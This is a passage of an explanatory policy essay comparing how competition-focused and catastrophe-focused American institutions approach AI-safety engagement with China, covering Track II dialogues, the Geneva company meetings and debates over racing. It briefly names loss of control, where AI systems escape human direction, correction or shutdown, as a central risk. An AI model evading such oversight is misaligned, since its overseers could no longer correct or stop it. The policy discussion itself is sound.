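# US–China Engagement on AI Safety: How Competition-Minded and Catastrophe-Minded Institutions Disagree

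## Two founding purposes and what each implies about China

The United States and China build most of the world's strongest artificial intelligence (AI), and Americans who work on AI policy disagree about whether the two countries should cooperate to make it safe. Cooperation could range from a private meeting of scientists to a treaty that would cap what either country may build. Supporters argue that an AI system beyond anyone's control would endanger Chinese and Americans alike. Critics see China as a hostile power that would break its promises, and they worry that anything that makes Chinese AI more reliable also strengthens the Chinese military.

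The institution a person works for, and in particular what its founders feared, might be a better guide than party to that person's views on engaging with China. Party is a poor guide even among senators. In May 2026, as the Trump administration prepared to open talks with Beijing on AI, Semafor gathered the views of three of them. Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to the idea, and the Republican James Lankford supported it. Richard Blumenthal, another Democrat, doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and thought the talks would probably involve theft of intellectual property. Some of the institutions in this debate were founded to keep the United States ahead of China, and others to stop new technologies from causing a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction.

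An institution's founding frame is the main danger its founders set it up to address. The frame shapes which questions the staff ask and which policies they favour. In the competition frame, the main danger is that a rival state, here China, gains the lead in AI and uses it. In the catastrophic-risk frame, the main danger is AI itself, which could cause mass harm or extinction no matter who builds it. Much of the worry in the second camp is about loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system.

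A crux is a question whose answer, if it changed, would change a person's position on a larger dispute. People who hold the same position can have different cruxes. Suppose an analyst opposes any AI agreement with China because she expects Beijing to cheat. Her crux is verification, or whether each party can check that the other is keeping the agreement, so a reliable way to inspect Chinese data centres ought to win her over. Her colleague also opposes any agreement, but because he wants the United States to have the strongest AI no matter what. Inspections won't change his mind.

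### From talking to agreeing limits

Engagement means any deliberate contact with Chinese counterparts on AI risk. Diplomats classify such contact by who takes part. In Track I talks, officials meet officials. Track II talks involve only private experts, who can speak more freely because they cannot commit their governments to anything. Track 1.5 talks mix officials with private experts. The right track depends partly on how sensitive the subject is. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends that the two governments exchange information on emerging threats in their official dialogue and leave less sensitive subjects to Track II.

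Engagement also varies in how much each side has to give. At the lowest level, each side explains what worries it. At the second, the two sides share techniques, such as a method for finding out whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon. Dual use becomes a problem here because the same technique can serve both safety and the rival's military or commercial strength. At the third level, they coordinate tests so that laboratories in both countries examine their models in comparable ways, perhaps even together. At the highest, both governments promise not to build or do certain things, and each then needs to know whether the other has kept its word.

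Misjudging the other side generally does more harm at each higher level of engagement, but a higher level doesn't always require more contact. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) distinguishes coordination, in which parties acknowledge shared views or pursue common goals independently and in parallel, from collaboration, in which they pursue the goals jointly. Its example of coordination is the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which ministers from 27 nations and the European Union signed. Two countries could likewise agree on a limit and each keep to it at home, with less contact between their engineers than a single joint test would need. The Carnegie Endowment argues that, for now, it matters far more that both countries get better at building AI safely than that they agree to do the same things.

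### Eight institutions and their founders

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) is the clearest example of the competition frame. Congress created this temporary advisory body in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2019, which set aside $10 million for it, as Edwards reported in *FY 2019 NDAA to Authorize $10M for AI National Security Commission* (2018). According to NSCAI's *Final Report*, Congress told the 15 commissioners to examine AI in terms of national competitiveness and the means to sustain technological advantage, with military risks and ethical concerns listed later. NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) describes the commission's aim since its inception as speeding up American efforts "to win the AI competition".

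NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, a chapter of the final report, locates the danger in who holds the technology. After reviewing China's research papers, start-ups and telecoms firms, it says none of this would be a security concern if the country were not led by a "single-party authoritarian regime that threatens American interests". Even so, the commissioners listed two prerequisites for winning, and the second was to establish principles for continued cooperation with competitors. They wanted "targeted disentanglement" in sensitive sectors, not a general end to joint research.

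NSCAI's blueprint for carrying out the chapter proposes two official dialogues with Beijing. The State Department would lead one on science and technology, to seek joint work on problems such as climate change and natural disasters and to let each side air complaints. The other, a Strategic Security Dialogue, would cover how each side tests AI-enabled and autonomous weapons, what its doctrine for them is, and which confidence-building measures might prevent an accidental escalation. The commissioners wanted to keep it separate so that quarrels elsewhere in the relationship would not disrupt it, and they noted that China had resisted such a dialogue for nearly a decade. The commission was therefore keen to talk to China, but it put loss of control over AI on neither agenda.

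When the commission closed in October 2021, its chair, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, kept the team together as the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) and committed his own money to it, according to *As National AI Panel Shuts Down, New Think Tank Emerges* (Miller, 2021). SCSP's founding announcement, *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021), promises recommendations "to strengthen America's long-term global competitiveness" and takes as its model a Cold War study group that Nelson Rockefeller launched in 1956 and Henry Kissinger led. The announcement never mentions China, but later accounts do. According to a magazine feature in AI Today (2025), Kissinger suggested to Schmidt that they revive the old model to focus on AI and the threat from China. In a conversation at George Washington University (2022), Robert Work, who helped lead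 the commission and then joined SCSP's board, described the rivalry as a technical competition that "we must win". SCSP (2026) later restated its mission in nearly the same words as the founding announcement.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, fits the competition frame less neatly. Kurt Campbell and Michèle Flournoy founded it in 2007 to "reclaim the pragmatic center in the national security debate" (CNAS, *About the Center for a New American Security*, 2012). The debates at its launch covered the war in Iraq, the future of American ground forces and the security problems awaiting the next president, but not AI or China (CNAS 2007). In 2009 the Hewlett Foundation gave it $160,000 to help build an American consensus on nuclear policy toward Beijing (Hewlett Foundation, *Center for a New American Security*). CNAS now says that it designs its research "to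 advance U.S. interests and strategy", and on that basis it belongs on the competition side. However, it takes no institutional positions, so its reports represent only their authors' views.

On the other side, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) is the oldest of the group. EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* lists its five founders in 2014 as Jaan Tallinn, Max Tegmark, Viktoriya Krakovna, Anthony Aguirre and Meia Chita-Tegmark. CSER, a sister organisation at Cambridge University, reprinted FLI's first mission statement in *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014). The statement refers to "safeguarding life" and to humanity steering its own course through new technologies, without mentioning any country. The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* reported that Musk gave the institute, then run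 by volunteers, $10 million in January 2015 to pass on to researchers.

Three younger institutions share this outlook. Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang started the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) in San Francisco in 2022 to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Tallinn also sits on the CAIS board, according to *Jaan Tallinn*, a biography from the Singapore Conference on AI. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began at Oxford in 2018 under the political scientist Allan Dafoe. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) grew out of the research group Rethink Priorities in 2023.

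The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University belongs to both camps. Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown* announced a centre to analyse "the national security implications of emerging technologies". Its first director, Jason Matheny, had run the intelligence community's research agency and was an NSCAI commissioner. Its lead analyst, William Hannas, had been the main analyst of Chinese science and technology at a CIA open-source centre. But Muehlhauser (2019), *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*, announced that CSET's first $55 million came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risk and now called Coefficient Giving. CSET later put its funding for 2019 to 2025 at more than $100 million, with Open Philanthropy as its main funder.

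The foundation explained itself in Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. Security policymakers, it wrote, are often "overly focused on technological superiority", which does nothing to prevent accidents or arms-race dynamics, and the single-minded pursuit of superiority could make both much worse. It credited this view to *Technology Roulette*, a report that Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, had written for CNAS. In other words, an argument against racing came out of a think tank on the competition side, and a funder from the other side spent $55 million partly on the strength of it. (The same funder later gave more than $5 million to CNAS itself for work on AI governance.)

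CSET's early writing on China seems to combine the two purposes. *Great Powers Must Talk to Each Other About AI* calls for "selective and pragmatic engagement" with Beijing and Moscow, but concedes that safety work with a rival's military may make the rival's systems more reliable. A policy brief by Imbrie and Kania proposes AI safety and security measures that great powers might find feasible despite that risk.

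| Institution | Year | Founders and early money | Stated purpose | Position on China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSCAI | 2018 | Congress; $10 million for fiscal 2019 | Advance AI for US national security and defence | A rival to beat, with two official dialogues |
| SCSP | 2021 | Eric Schmidt, with his own money | Strengthen long-term US competitiveness | A technical competition to win, in Work's account |
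| CNAS | 2007 | Kurt Campbell and Michèle Flournoy; by 2012, more than 250 donors plus government contracts | Strong, pragmatic and principled security policy | None as an institution |
| FLI | 2014 | Tallinn, Tegmark and three others; Musk's $10 million in 2015 | Safeguard life as technology advances | None in its mission; its policy director argued for cooperation in 2024 |
| CAIS | 2022 | Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang | Reduce large-scale risks from AI | None in its purpose |
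| GovAI | 2018 | Allan Dafoe, at Oxford | Help humanity through the transition to advanced AI | None in its purpose; an early affiliate studied Chinese AI in Beijing |
| IAPS | 2023 | A team from Rethink Priorities | Reduce risks from the most advanced AI | None in its purpose |
| CSET | 2019 | Jason Matheny; $55 million from Open Philanthropy | Analyse the security implications of new technology | Selective engagement, in its authors' writing |

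The last column is lopsided because the competition frame includes a view about China and the catastrophic-risk frame does not. People who adopt the catastrophic-risk frame have to work out a China policy from other premises, and they could in principle arrive at very different policies.

### Drexel's case for outcompeting China

In *Promethean Rivalry* (CNAS, 2025), Bill Drexel, then at CNAS, gives a competition-minded answer to the catastrophic-risk camp's concern. He had already written a report on AI catastrophes with Caleb Withers (CNAS, 2024), and *Promethean Rivalry* accepts that AI in biology, cyberspace and nuclear systems could set off severe global crises. He asks what the United States can do about these risks without assuming that China will change.

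He rates the potential for cooperation in four areas where the rivalry could change the world. He considers it low for the norms of warfare and the ethics of genetic engineering, and negligible for the use of AI in state power, meaning surveillance, censorship and their democratic counterparts. Catastrophic risks get the highest rating, "medium-low".

Drexel argues that the two governments can influence catastrophic risk through diplomatic agreements, international industry forums, and domestic safety culture, meaning how carefully a country's own developers and officials behave. Of these, he thinks China's deficient safety culture is likely the greatest source of danger. Writers at CNAS had already been making that point; a 2023 commentary in Foreign Affairs warned that Beijing's haste had invited disaster before. In Drexel's view, a limited diplomatic agreement does little to change a culture,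 but if the rest of the world adopts American AI, fewer countries will depend on Chinese systems and habits. He therefore concludes that outcompeting China in spreading AI "may be more efficacious" than limited agreements on safety.

Two further arguments support this. The first is that many poorer countries suspect that talk of existential risk is a pretext for keeping the technology from them. China encourages the suspicion, so when Washington dwells on risk, it drives these countries to buy from China, which has the worse safety record. The second is that a wide American lead would let the United States set the norms. With an uncooperative China, Drexel said in the CNAS (2025) announcement, "even near-equal AI capabilities between the superpowers become hazardous", because each side would cut corners to get ahead. Some people fear that racing is itself the danger. Drexel replies that the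 race is already under way and that there are "no better feasible alternatives".

Drexel still recommends that the United States continue and even amplify its diplomacy on military AI, on nuclear command and, more discreetly, on AI safety. He says outright that the dangers require cooperation between the superpowers, but he doubts whether they can achieve it.

The argument seems strongest on exports and weakest on what happens inside China. American success in Kenya or Indonesia would not make a laboratory in Beijing more careful, and a laboratory that is losing might well hurry. The argument also depends heavily on the kind of accident one expects. Drexel compares loss of control to NotPetya, the 2017 cyberattack that spread far beyond its target and also hit Russia. That attack was costly, but the world recovered. He treats an AI that surpasses humanity and threatens its survival as a theoretical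 concern. Someone who expects that second kind of accident from American laboratories as readily as from Chinese ones will find little comfort in an American lead. Drexel has since moved to the Hudson Institute, and his *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (2026) is still about competition.

### Aschenbrenner's race and the Future of Life Institute's reply

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, takes superhuman AI seriously but still wants to race. His 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted that someone would soon build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can, and that the US government would take control of the project by 2028. Superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would follow and give its owner a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons. He concluded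 that the United States must get there before China, writing, "The torch of liberty will not survive Xi getting AGI first." He admitted that reliable control of such systems is an unsolved problem and that failure could be catastrophic. But he thought people could solve it, and that a comfortable lead would help because the leader could use part of it to slow down and get safety right.

FLI published an answer by its policy director, *Panda vs. Eagle* (Brakel, 2024). The paper is a good example of how the catastrophic-risk frame generates a China policy, because it argues throughout from the American national interest. It starts from Aschenbrenner's own admission and argues that a race is worth running only if somebody can win it. If nobody can control the AI that the race produces, the country that builds it first loses along with everyone else, Americans included, and global limits on AI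 development look like the more sensible aim.

Brakel knows that not everyone will accept this. A reader might think the risk of extinction is small enough that the risk of permanent Chinese dominance outweighs it. Whether that justifies racing depends on how much racing would lower the chance of Chinese dominance and raise the chance of catastrophe, and on how bad each outcome would be. Brakel offers this reader another argument, which holds even if superintelligence is easy to control. If superintelligence would confer a decisive military advantage, China and Russia could see that coming too, and they would likely attack before the United States became unbeatable. The race therefore becomes more dangerous as Aschenbrenner persuades more people that superintelligence would confer this advantage.

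Brakel grants that seeking cooperation would be foolish if China will race ahead regardless. He names Chinese officials and scientists who resist any restraint, and others, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, who have warned that reckless development could threaten humanity. In September 2024 he judged that those urging caution "seem to be winning out for now".

Brakel's first argument is hard to reject for anyone who assigns a real probability to loss of control, though it doesn't by itself answer Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead would give time for safety. The argument about pre-emptive war is weaker. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but the United States never attacked the Soviet bomb programme, and Brakel gives no reason to think AI would follow the Israeli precedent. Warnings from eminent Chinese scientists show what those scientists think, but they are weaker evidence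 that Beijing would sign an agreement or keep it, which is what Drexel doubts.

The three writers disagree less about values than one might expect, since none of them wants a catastrophe or Chinese dominance. They disagree mainly about how likely loss of control is when a careful country builds the system, whether a lead makes the leader more careful or merely faster, and whether Beijing would make and keep a useful agreement. A person could change camps by changing their answer to any of these questions.

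### What each frame predicts

If an institution's founding purpose determines its view of China, people from competition-minded and catastrophe-minded institutions should start to disagree at some rung of the ladder, and their disagreement should grow at higher rungs.

The two kinds of institution would probably disagree only narrowly about talks with China. Competition-minded institutions can be expected to support official talks with a short agenda, mainly to prevent an accidental war, and to be suspicious of anything that might leak technology or lend Beijing prestige. Catastrophe-minded institutions can be expected to favor official and unofficial talks enthusiastically, put loss of control of AI at the top of the agenda, and want the talks to continue when relations worsen.

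Both frames give reasons to withhold some techniques, but the techniques differ. Someone who fears China should refuse to share anything that makes Chinese systems more dependable, even if it also makes them safer, because dependability makes weapons more effective. Someone who fears AI should want every laboratory, including those in China, to use good safety techniques, but should hesitate to share techniques that speed up AI in general, even with an ally.

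Institutions focused on competition have reason to coordinate tests with allies and exclude China, because a serious test reveals what a model can do and where it fails. Those focused on catastrophic risk consider an untested model dangerous wherever it is, so for them Chinese participation is a large part of the purpose of coordinated testing.

People who hold the two frames should disagree most about limits. Those who hold the competition frame think a limit hurts the leader more than the follower, so they should reject one unless it preserves the American lead and can be verified well enough to catch a determined cheater. Those who hold the catastrophic-risk frame see limits as the purpose of the other three levels. They should be willing to give up some of the American lead to get limits, and to accept imperfect verification if they think the alternative is bad enough.

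## Unofficial dialogues between American and Chinese experts

Talking requires less of both sides than any other kind of engagement, and private experts can continue when their governments have stopped. Kimmel reports in *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* that Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, counts twelve Track II dialogues on AI between China and the West.

### How a Track II dialogue works

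IAPS published *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) as a guide for people who organise meetings on AI safety. It explains in some detail how to run a Track II dialogue.

An American and a Chinese institution often convene a dialogue together. Foundations often pay for it, and a poor choice of donor can damage its credibility. The Pugwash Conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Iron Curtain from 1957 to discuss nuclear weapons, seem to have lost credibility in the United States because much of their funding came from Cyrus Eaton, whom critics thought biased towards communism. Guest and colleagues therefore advise organisers to find a foundation that has no strong ties to a political party and is not known as a hawk or a dove.

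The convenors then pick people who hold no government post but know people who do. According to the study, good participants follow the meeting's rules, can look beyond official positions and have connections to the groups the dialogue hopes to influence. Those connections distinguish the meeting from an academic seminar. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) described the participants in one such series as influential experts with close government ties.

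Guest and colleagues recommend the Chatham House rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. Organisers can also keep some or all of the guest list from the public to protect people whose careers might suffer, though Guest and colleagues don't think anyone could or should hide it from the governments. But secrecy can reduce a meeting's legitimacy. Paul Berg, the main organiser of the 1975 Asilomar conference on the hazards of genetic engineering, thought that inviting journalists had made its recommendations more legitimate.

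Some dialogues publish nothing for years, and others produce formal advice. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025) came out of four days of off-the-record talks in Beijing on the digital economy. It names the delegates and gives recommendations, but doesn't attribute remarks to anyone.

The least clear part of these dialogues is how their results reach governments. Guest and colleagues expect much of the influence to come from participants talking privately to their own organisations afterwards. David Edelman, a former American official who now takes part in a Track II dialogue, said in Brookings' podcast *From Geneva* (2026) that officials have no time for hundred-hour dialogues and 50-page studies. They rely on outsiders to explore ideas, he said, and can deny any connection with the outcome. Track 1.5 talks are more direct because officials take part.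 MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) covers one held in Beijing in August 2026, which brought Chinese agencies and think tanks together with American participants from the Asia Society and elsewhere.

### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

Edelman's own dialogue is among the best documented. In July 2019, Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) held a session on AI at a forum in Beijing. Afterwards the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, approached Fu Ying, the centre's chair and a former vice foreign minister, about a dialogue on AI and national security. Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, gave this account in the Brookings webinar *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations between the United States and China?* (2025). The two teams first met in October 2019. The Berggruen Institute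 and the Minderoo Foundation, which Andrew Forrest founded, funded the dialogue.

Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, said in the webinar that he had worried about an arms race between two governments that barely communicated about AI. He feared that each might misread what the other was building and end up in a conflict neither wanted. He also thought that rules for nuclear weapons had begun between the superpowers and then spread to other countries, and that rules for AI might do the same.

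The teams kept everything confidential for more than a year. Fu and John Allen, a retired Marine general who was then president of Brookings, gave the first public account in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (2020). The two sides had discussed whether AI-enabled weapons should have forbidden targets, how human oversight could prevent escalation, what data the weapons should learn from, and which international norms to promote. They agreed that such weapons should comply with international law and operate under appropriate human control, and that the talks should continue. Fu and Allen wrote that these were the experts' views and not necessarily their governments'.

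This was close to the agenda that NSCAI wanted American officials to take up with Beijing. It dealt mostly with accidental war between two rivals, which worries competition-minded people as much as anyone.

Before the early rounds, each side wrote memos on topics such as how AI systems fail. Meserole thought those memos were among the teams' most useful work. American officers who believe the Chinese don't understand these failures, and so won't guard against them, have a reason to skip safeguards and deploy sooner. They lose that reason if a memo shows that the Chinese do understand.

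The two sides also played games based on scenarios in which an AI-enabled weapon caused an accident. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution wrote the scenarios so that nobody could tell which country was at fault. At in-person meetings, Americans and Chinese played on the same team. Sometimes each side proposed the scenarios, and Schneider found that its choices showed what it feared most.

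The most visible product of these dialogues is a glossary. According to Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024), the Chinese side proposed 64 terms and the Americans 42, and they reached a joint interpretation of 25. For the first six terms, which included "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality", the teams compared definitions each government's agencies had already published rather than trying to write shared ones. Brookings published the *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* in August 2024. The teams added nine terms in March 2025 and one more in January 2026.

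One new term in ten months is slow progress in a field like AI, and lends some support to the objection that talks substitute for action. Kimmel, a former American diplomat and now a fellow at GovAI, warns that both governments may have reasons to talk and do nothing, since talks make a country look responsible and can delay binding rules. Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, calls Track II talks valuable but no substitute for direct contact between governments. The organisers more or less agree. Xiao said think tanks should do preparatory work until governments are ready, and noted that the five established nuclear powers had needed ten years to agree on their own glossary. Ryan Hass of Brookings described progress as "very jagged", with some rounds that seem to achieve nothing.

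The objection holds only if the unofficial talks displace something better. In 2019 there were no sustained official talks on AI, so the likely alternative was no dialogue at all. The objection is stronger now that the governments have agreed to talk, because either one could cite active unofficial (Track II) talks as proof of its good faith.

Members of the two delegations have also jointly published *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a paper by Melanie Sisson of Brookings with replies from three colleagues. Sisson divides a military crisis caused by AI into four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. She offers three ways for governments to rank which causes to govern first: by risk (probability times seriousness), by the number of foreseeable scenarios, or by how soon the technology will be ready for use. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua replies that nobody has the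 data to calculate the probabilities, and would start with the technologies nearest to deployment while watching for surprises. He adds that human control has to be demonstrable, because in many systems the person in charge merely approves the machine's recommendations.

Colin Kahl, a former undersecretary of defence who leads the American delegation, raises the problem of verification. An inspector can count missiles but can't easily tell whether a drone runs AI software, and an inspection thorough enough to find out might expose military secrets. He therefore prefers measures that need little inspection, such as advance notice of exercises with AI-enabled weapons, or a mutual pledge not to use AI to interfere with the other side's nuclear command. Xiao spends much of her reply on mistrust, and says that China sees American technology controls as an attempt to contain it. These differences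 are easy to see because the contributions are signed separately.

One concern is whether the Chinese members can speak freely and whether they report to the state. Tsinghua CISS's list of its team includes two retired senior colonels and a director at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, and ends with "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified". An American participant should assume that the Chinese government will hear about anything important. But Track II only works if people report back, and Americans such as Kahl have their own contacts in Washington. Edelman responds that the dialogue relies on mutual interest and doesn't need trust.

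The Chinese participants' candour is harder to judge. In the webinar, the Chinese speakers spoke openly about their uncertainty over AGI. Lu Chuanying, a Shanghai scholar, doubted that current methods would lead to it, while Xiao described a fierce debate inside China. But when a journalist asked how the two countries' military uses of AI differed, only Schneider answered. She said that the United States had published its policies and that participants in the dialogue were still waiting for Chinese ones. Guest and colleagues concede that closer ties to the state may limit what Chinese participants can say, and note that Soviet scientists at Pugwash were in a similar position. Their statements about Chinese military policy probably deserve less weight than their opinions about the technology.

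Some competition-minded critics doubt Beijing's motives. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China strongly favours arms control for AI because it intends to cheat. CFR's *How Trump should approach AI talks with China* says that China is extremely sceptical of arms control. These accounts are hard to reconcile, which is a reason to spend time with well-connected Chinese experts, even guarded ones.

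Since 2019, the agenda has moved from the military concerns of the competition frame, and much of the dialogue is now about loss of control, the central concern of the catastrophic-risk frame. Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025) describes a meeting in Dubai about how to sort AI risks into tiers and what each side means by "loss of control". According to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round* (2026), more than 40 people met in Munich in February 2026 for the fourteenth round, where they discussed how to keep AI systems from escaping control and how terrorists or criminals might misuse them. The Americans may have persuaded their counterparts, or both sides may have become more concerned as AI models improved.

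### The company meetings in Geneva

In January 2024 the Financial Times revealed that Western AI companies had met Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic, both American, and Cohere, which is Canadian, sent scientists and policy experts. The Chinese experts came from Tsinghua University and other state-backed institutions. Firstpost's *US-based AI companies like OpenAI, Anthropic have been secretly engaging* (2024) names the convenor as the Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation. Google DeepMind knew about the talks but didn't attend, and neither did the big Chinese developers ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu.

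The participants discussed the risks of more powerful AI and how to encourage investment in safety research. In the long term, they wanted a scientific way to build more advanced systems safely. Firstpost also mentions misinformation and threats to social cohesion, and plans for later sessions on aligning AI with each society's laws and values. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies* quotes an unnamed source who thought international safety standards were impossible without agreement among "this group of actors".

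That seems to give the guest list too much credit. The Western side included people who build frontier models, but the best-known Chinese companies building them were absent. An understanding reached in Geneva could have influenced Chinese scientists and perhaps officials, but it couldn't have committed a Chinese company to anything. The Italian headline about a summit between American and Chinese companies is therefore misleading.

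The extent of the governments' involvement is also unclear. Il Sole 24 Ore writes that the organisers had briefed American, British and Chinese officials beforehand, while Firstpost writes that the officials supported the meetings. Both rely on the same anonymous negotiator. OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and Tsinghua declined to comment.

The fear that technical knowledge will leak is most serious at a meeting like this one, because the Western guests worked for companies with valuable secrets. Guest and colleagues warn that a leak could speed up AI development, leaving less time for safety work, and put dangerous systems in more hands. The prospect of a leak could also make companies keep their staff at home. They advise organisers to ban technical specifics, favour conceptual topics and consider leaving out researchers who work at the frontier. The Geneva organisers evidently didn't follow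 the last suggestion, at least for company staff.

Even so, they think the danger is small. A researcher who wants to share an idea can publish it or present it at a conference, and one who wants to keep it secret will be especially careful around Chinese colleagues. This answers the fear of careless talk well, but it does less to reassure someone in the competition frame, who may also object to sharing safety knowledge. Such a critic would be troubled by the memos on how AI fails even if they contained nothing about building a stronger model.

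### What the IAPS study recommends

Guest and Aird worked at IAPS and Heide at GovAI, so the study comes from the catastrophe-minded side. They drew on comparable past events, the literature on Track II diplomacy, and their own experience of AI governance, though they admitted having little experience of these dialogues in particular. They looked mainly at Pugwash, but also at Asilomar and a series of East–West workshops on AI ethics, and did not search for past cases systematically. In the literature, they relied especially on two handbooks by practitioners, which mostly concern violent conflicts between groups within a country. The study offers informed advice but can't show how often such dialogues succeed.

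They mainly hope that the meetings will help influential people in both countries understand the risks better and lead to deeper cooperation, such as a treaty. A public statement after a meeting could also help. Developers in each country may neglect safety because they assume the other country's developers will, and a statement showing that experts in both countries are worried weakens that assumption.

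Besides leaks, the authors fear that dialogues could backfire in two ways. A participant who hears that AI could become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe may go home wanting to build it first, a reaction the authors say they have seen in people in policy and research. Participants may also lose influence at home if others see them as consorting with an adversary or conducting foreign policy without permission. This happened to some of the Pugwash scientists, and Lyndon Johnson's administration kept its distance from their conferences for fear of political attack.

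Much of the advice is practical. Organisers should meet somewhere neutral, such as Singapore or Switzerland, and leave time for meals and excursions. They should invite people with varied opinions of the other country, and probably some from third countries, so that the meeting looks less like a contest. If the group gets stuck, a smaller one may do better. Indian and Pakistani submariners, for instance, might find common ground that a larger delegation could not. The advice also includes proposals to discuss, such as licences for the largest training runs, safety tests before release and a register of large clusters of AI chips.

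Unlike Brookings and Tsinghua, IAPS would invite mainly technical experts and spend little time on military uses of AI, because discussing national security encourages people to think that one side's gain is the other's loss. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams started with weapons and still went on to discuss loss of control, though perhaps they would have got there faster with the IAPS agenda. But a delegation led by retired generals and defence officials is harder to dismiss as naive, and its members know whom to contact at the Pentagon. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a separate series for leading scientists, are closer to the IAPS model.

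### Kissinger and Schmidt

Two of the men most closely associated with the competition frame also supported contacts with China. Henry Kissinger had been involved in Track II long before AI became an issue, and in October 2009 he and the former state councillor Tang Jiaxuan co-chaired the first high-level China–US Track II dialogue, according to Beijing Review (2023). He later lent his name to SCSP, Schmidt's project on competition with China. Yet in the last year of his life he and Allison published *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), whose subtitle says that America and China "must work together to avert catastrophe". The dangers it raises include viruses made by small groups with AI's help and machines that threaten humanity's mastery of the world, which are concerns of the catastrophic-risk frame.

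Outside his work at NSCAI and SCSP, Eric Schmidt assembled a working group in 2020 to develop ideas on technology policy toward China for the Biden administration, according to The Wire China's *The Bridge Builder* (2022). The Tech Transparency Project, a critic of Schmidt, notes that he and Robert Work wrote in NSCAI's final report that China's plans and progress "should concern all Americans". But China Daily later reported that he had quoted Kissinger as saying the two countries can reach agreement on AI if they have common goals. CGTN's *Former Google CEO urges closer China-U.S. ties despite systemic differences* (2025) reports that he said in December 2025 that the two countries should work together more closely.

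Both outlets belong to the Chinese state, which likes to show prominent Americans calling for better relations, so the exact wording may not be reliable. The position itself is unsurprising, since Schmidt's own commission had recommended official talks. Both men wanted to talk as well as to win, much as American negotiators did in the Cold War.

### Evidence that a dialogue changed policy

Public evidence that any of these AI dialogues changed a government's policy is thin and circumstantial. The best candidate is Presidents Biden and Xi's November 2024 statement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Earlier that year, Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* had reported that the two teams shared this view. Kahl said in the webinar that he was proud the presidents had endorsed the principle. Forrest, who helped pay for the dialogue, seemed to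 credit the glossary for the endorsement.

The order of events is consistent with the dialogues having had an influence, but the idea was already circulating. Before the two presidents met in November 2023, experts told Breaking Defense that AI in nuclear command could be a key point of agreement, and China was already showing signs of interest. The teams may have helped produce those signs, or they may have adopted a view that officials in both capitals already held. An official's memoir or a briefing paper could show which happened. The glossary is an unlikely cause because it mostly lists the two sides' definitions side by side.

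The teams may also have helped bring about official talks. Fu and Allen called for contacts between the governments in December 2020, and Brookings says that the teams worked quietly in part to give both governments the confidence to talk directly. But the presidents did not agree to such talks until November 2023, and no public evidence shows that the dialogue affected the timing. Firstpost reports that the Geneva company meetings contributed to a UN Security Council discussion in July 2023 and to Britain's AI summit that November. The first Geneva meeting was also in July, so its ideas had little time to reach the Security Council.

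Influence on the Chinese side is even harder to trace. Xiao published an article criticising the idea of an "AI race" days before the May 2026 summit, where the two governments agreed to start a new official dialogue. The newsletter AI Safety in China describes such articles as helping to shape Chinese debate without representing official policy.

The historical evidence is somewhat better. Guest and colleagues report that Pugwash gets some credit for the Limited Test Ban Treaty and the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Asilomar has the clearest link to policy, because the US National Institutes of Health and similar bodies abroad adopted its recommendations. But only five of its 139 participants came from Soviet institutions, so its organisers never had to persuade a rival government.

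People who have negotiated officially with China tend to expect less from it than people in unofficial, or Track II, dialogues do. Kimmel asked seven former US officials and six people involved in Track II work on AI safety to rate twelve possible topics for official talks. The former officials gave only two topics better than even odds of a productive dialogue, nuclear risk and the use of AI to fix flaws in open-source software. The Track II group was more hopeful about nearly everything. Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable and largely agreed that the dangers were worth discussing, so they disagreed mainly about what Beijing would agree to. The sample was small and drawn largely from Kimmel's own contacts, so these results are weak evidence.

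## Joint statements by Chinese and Western scientists

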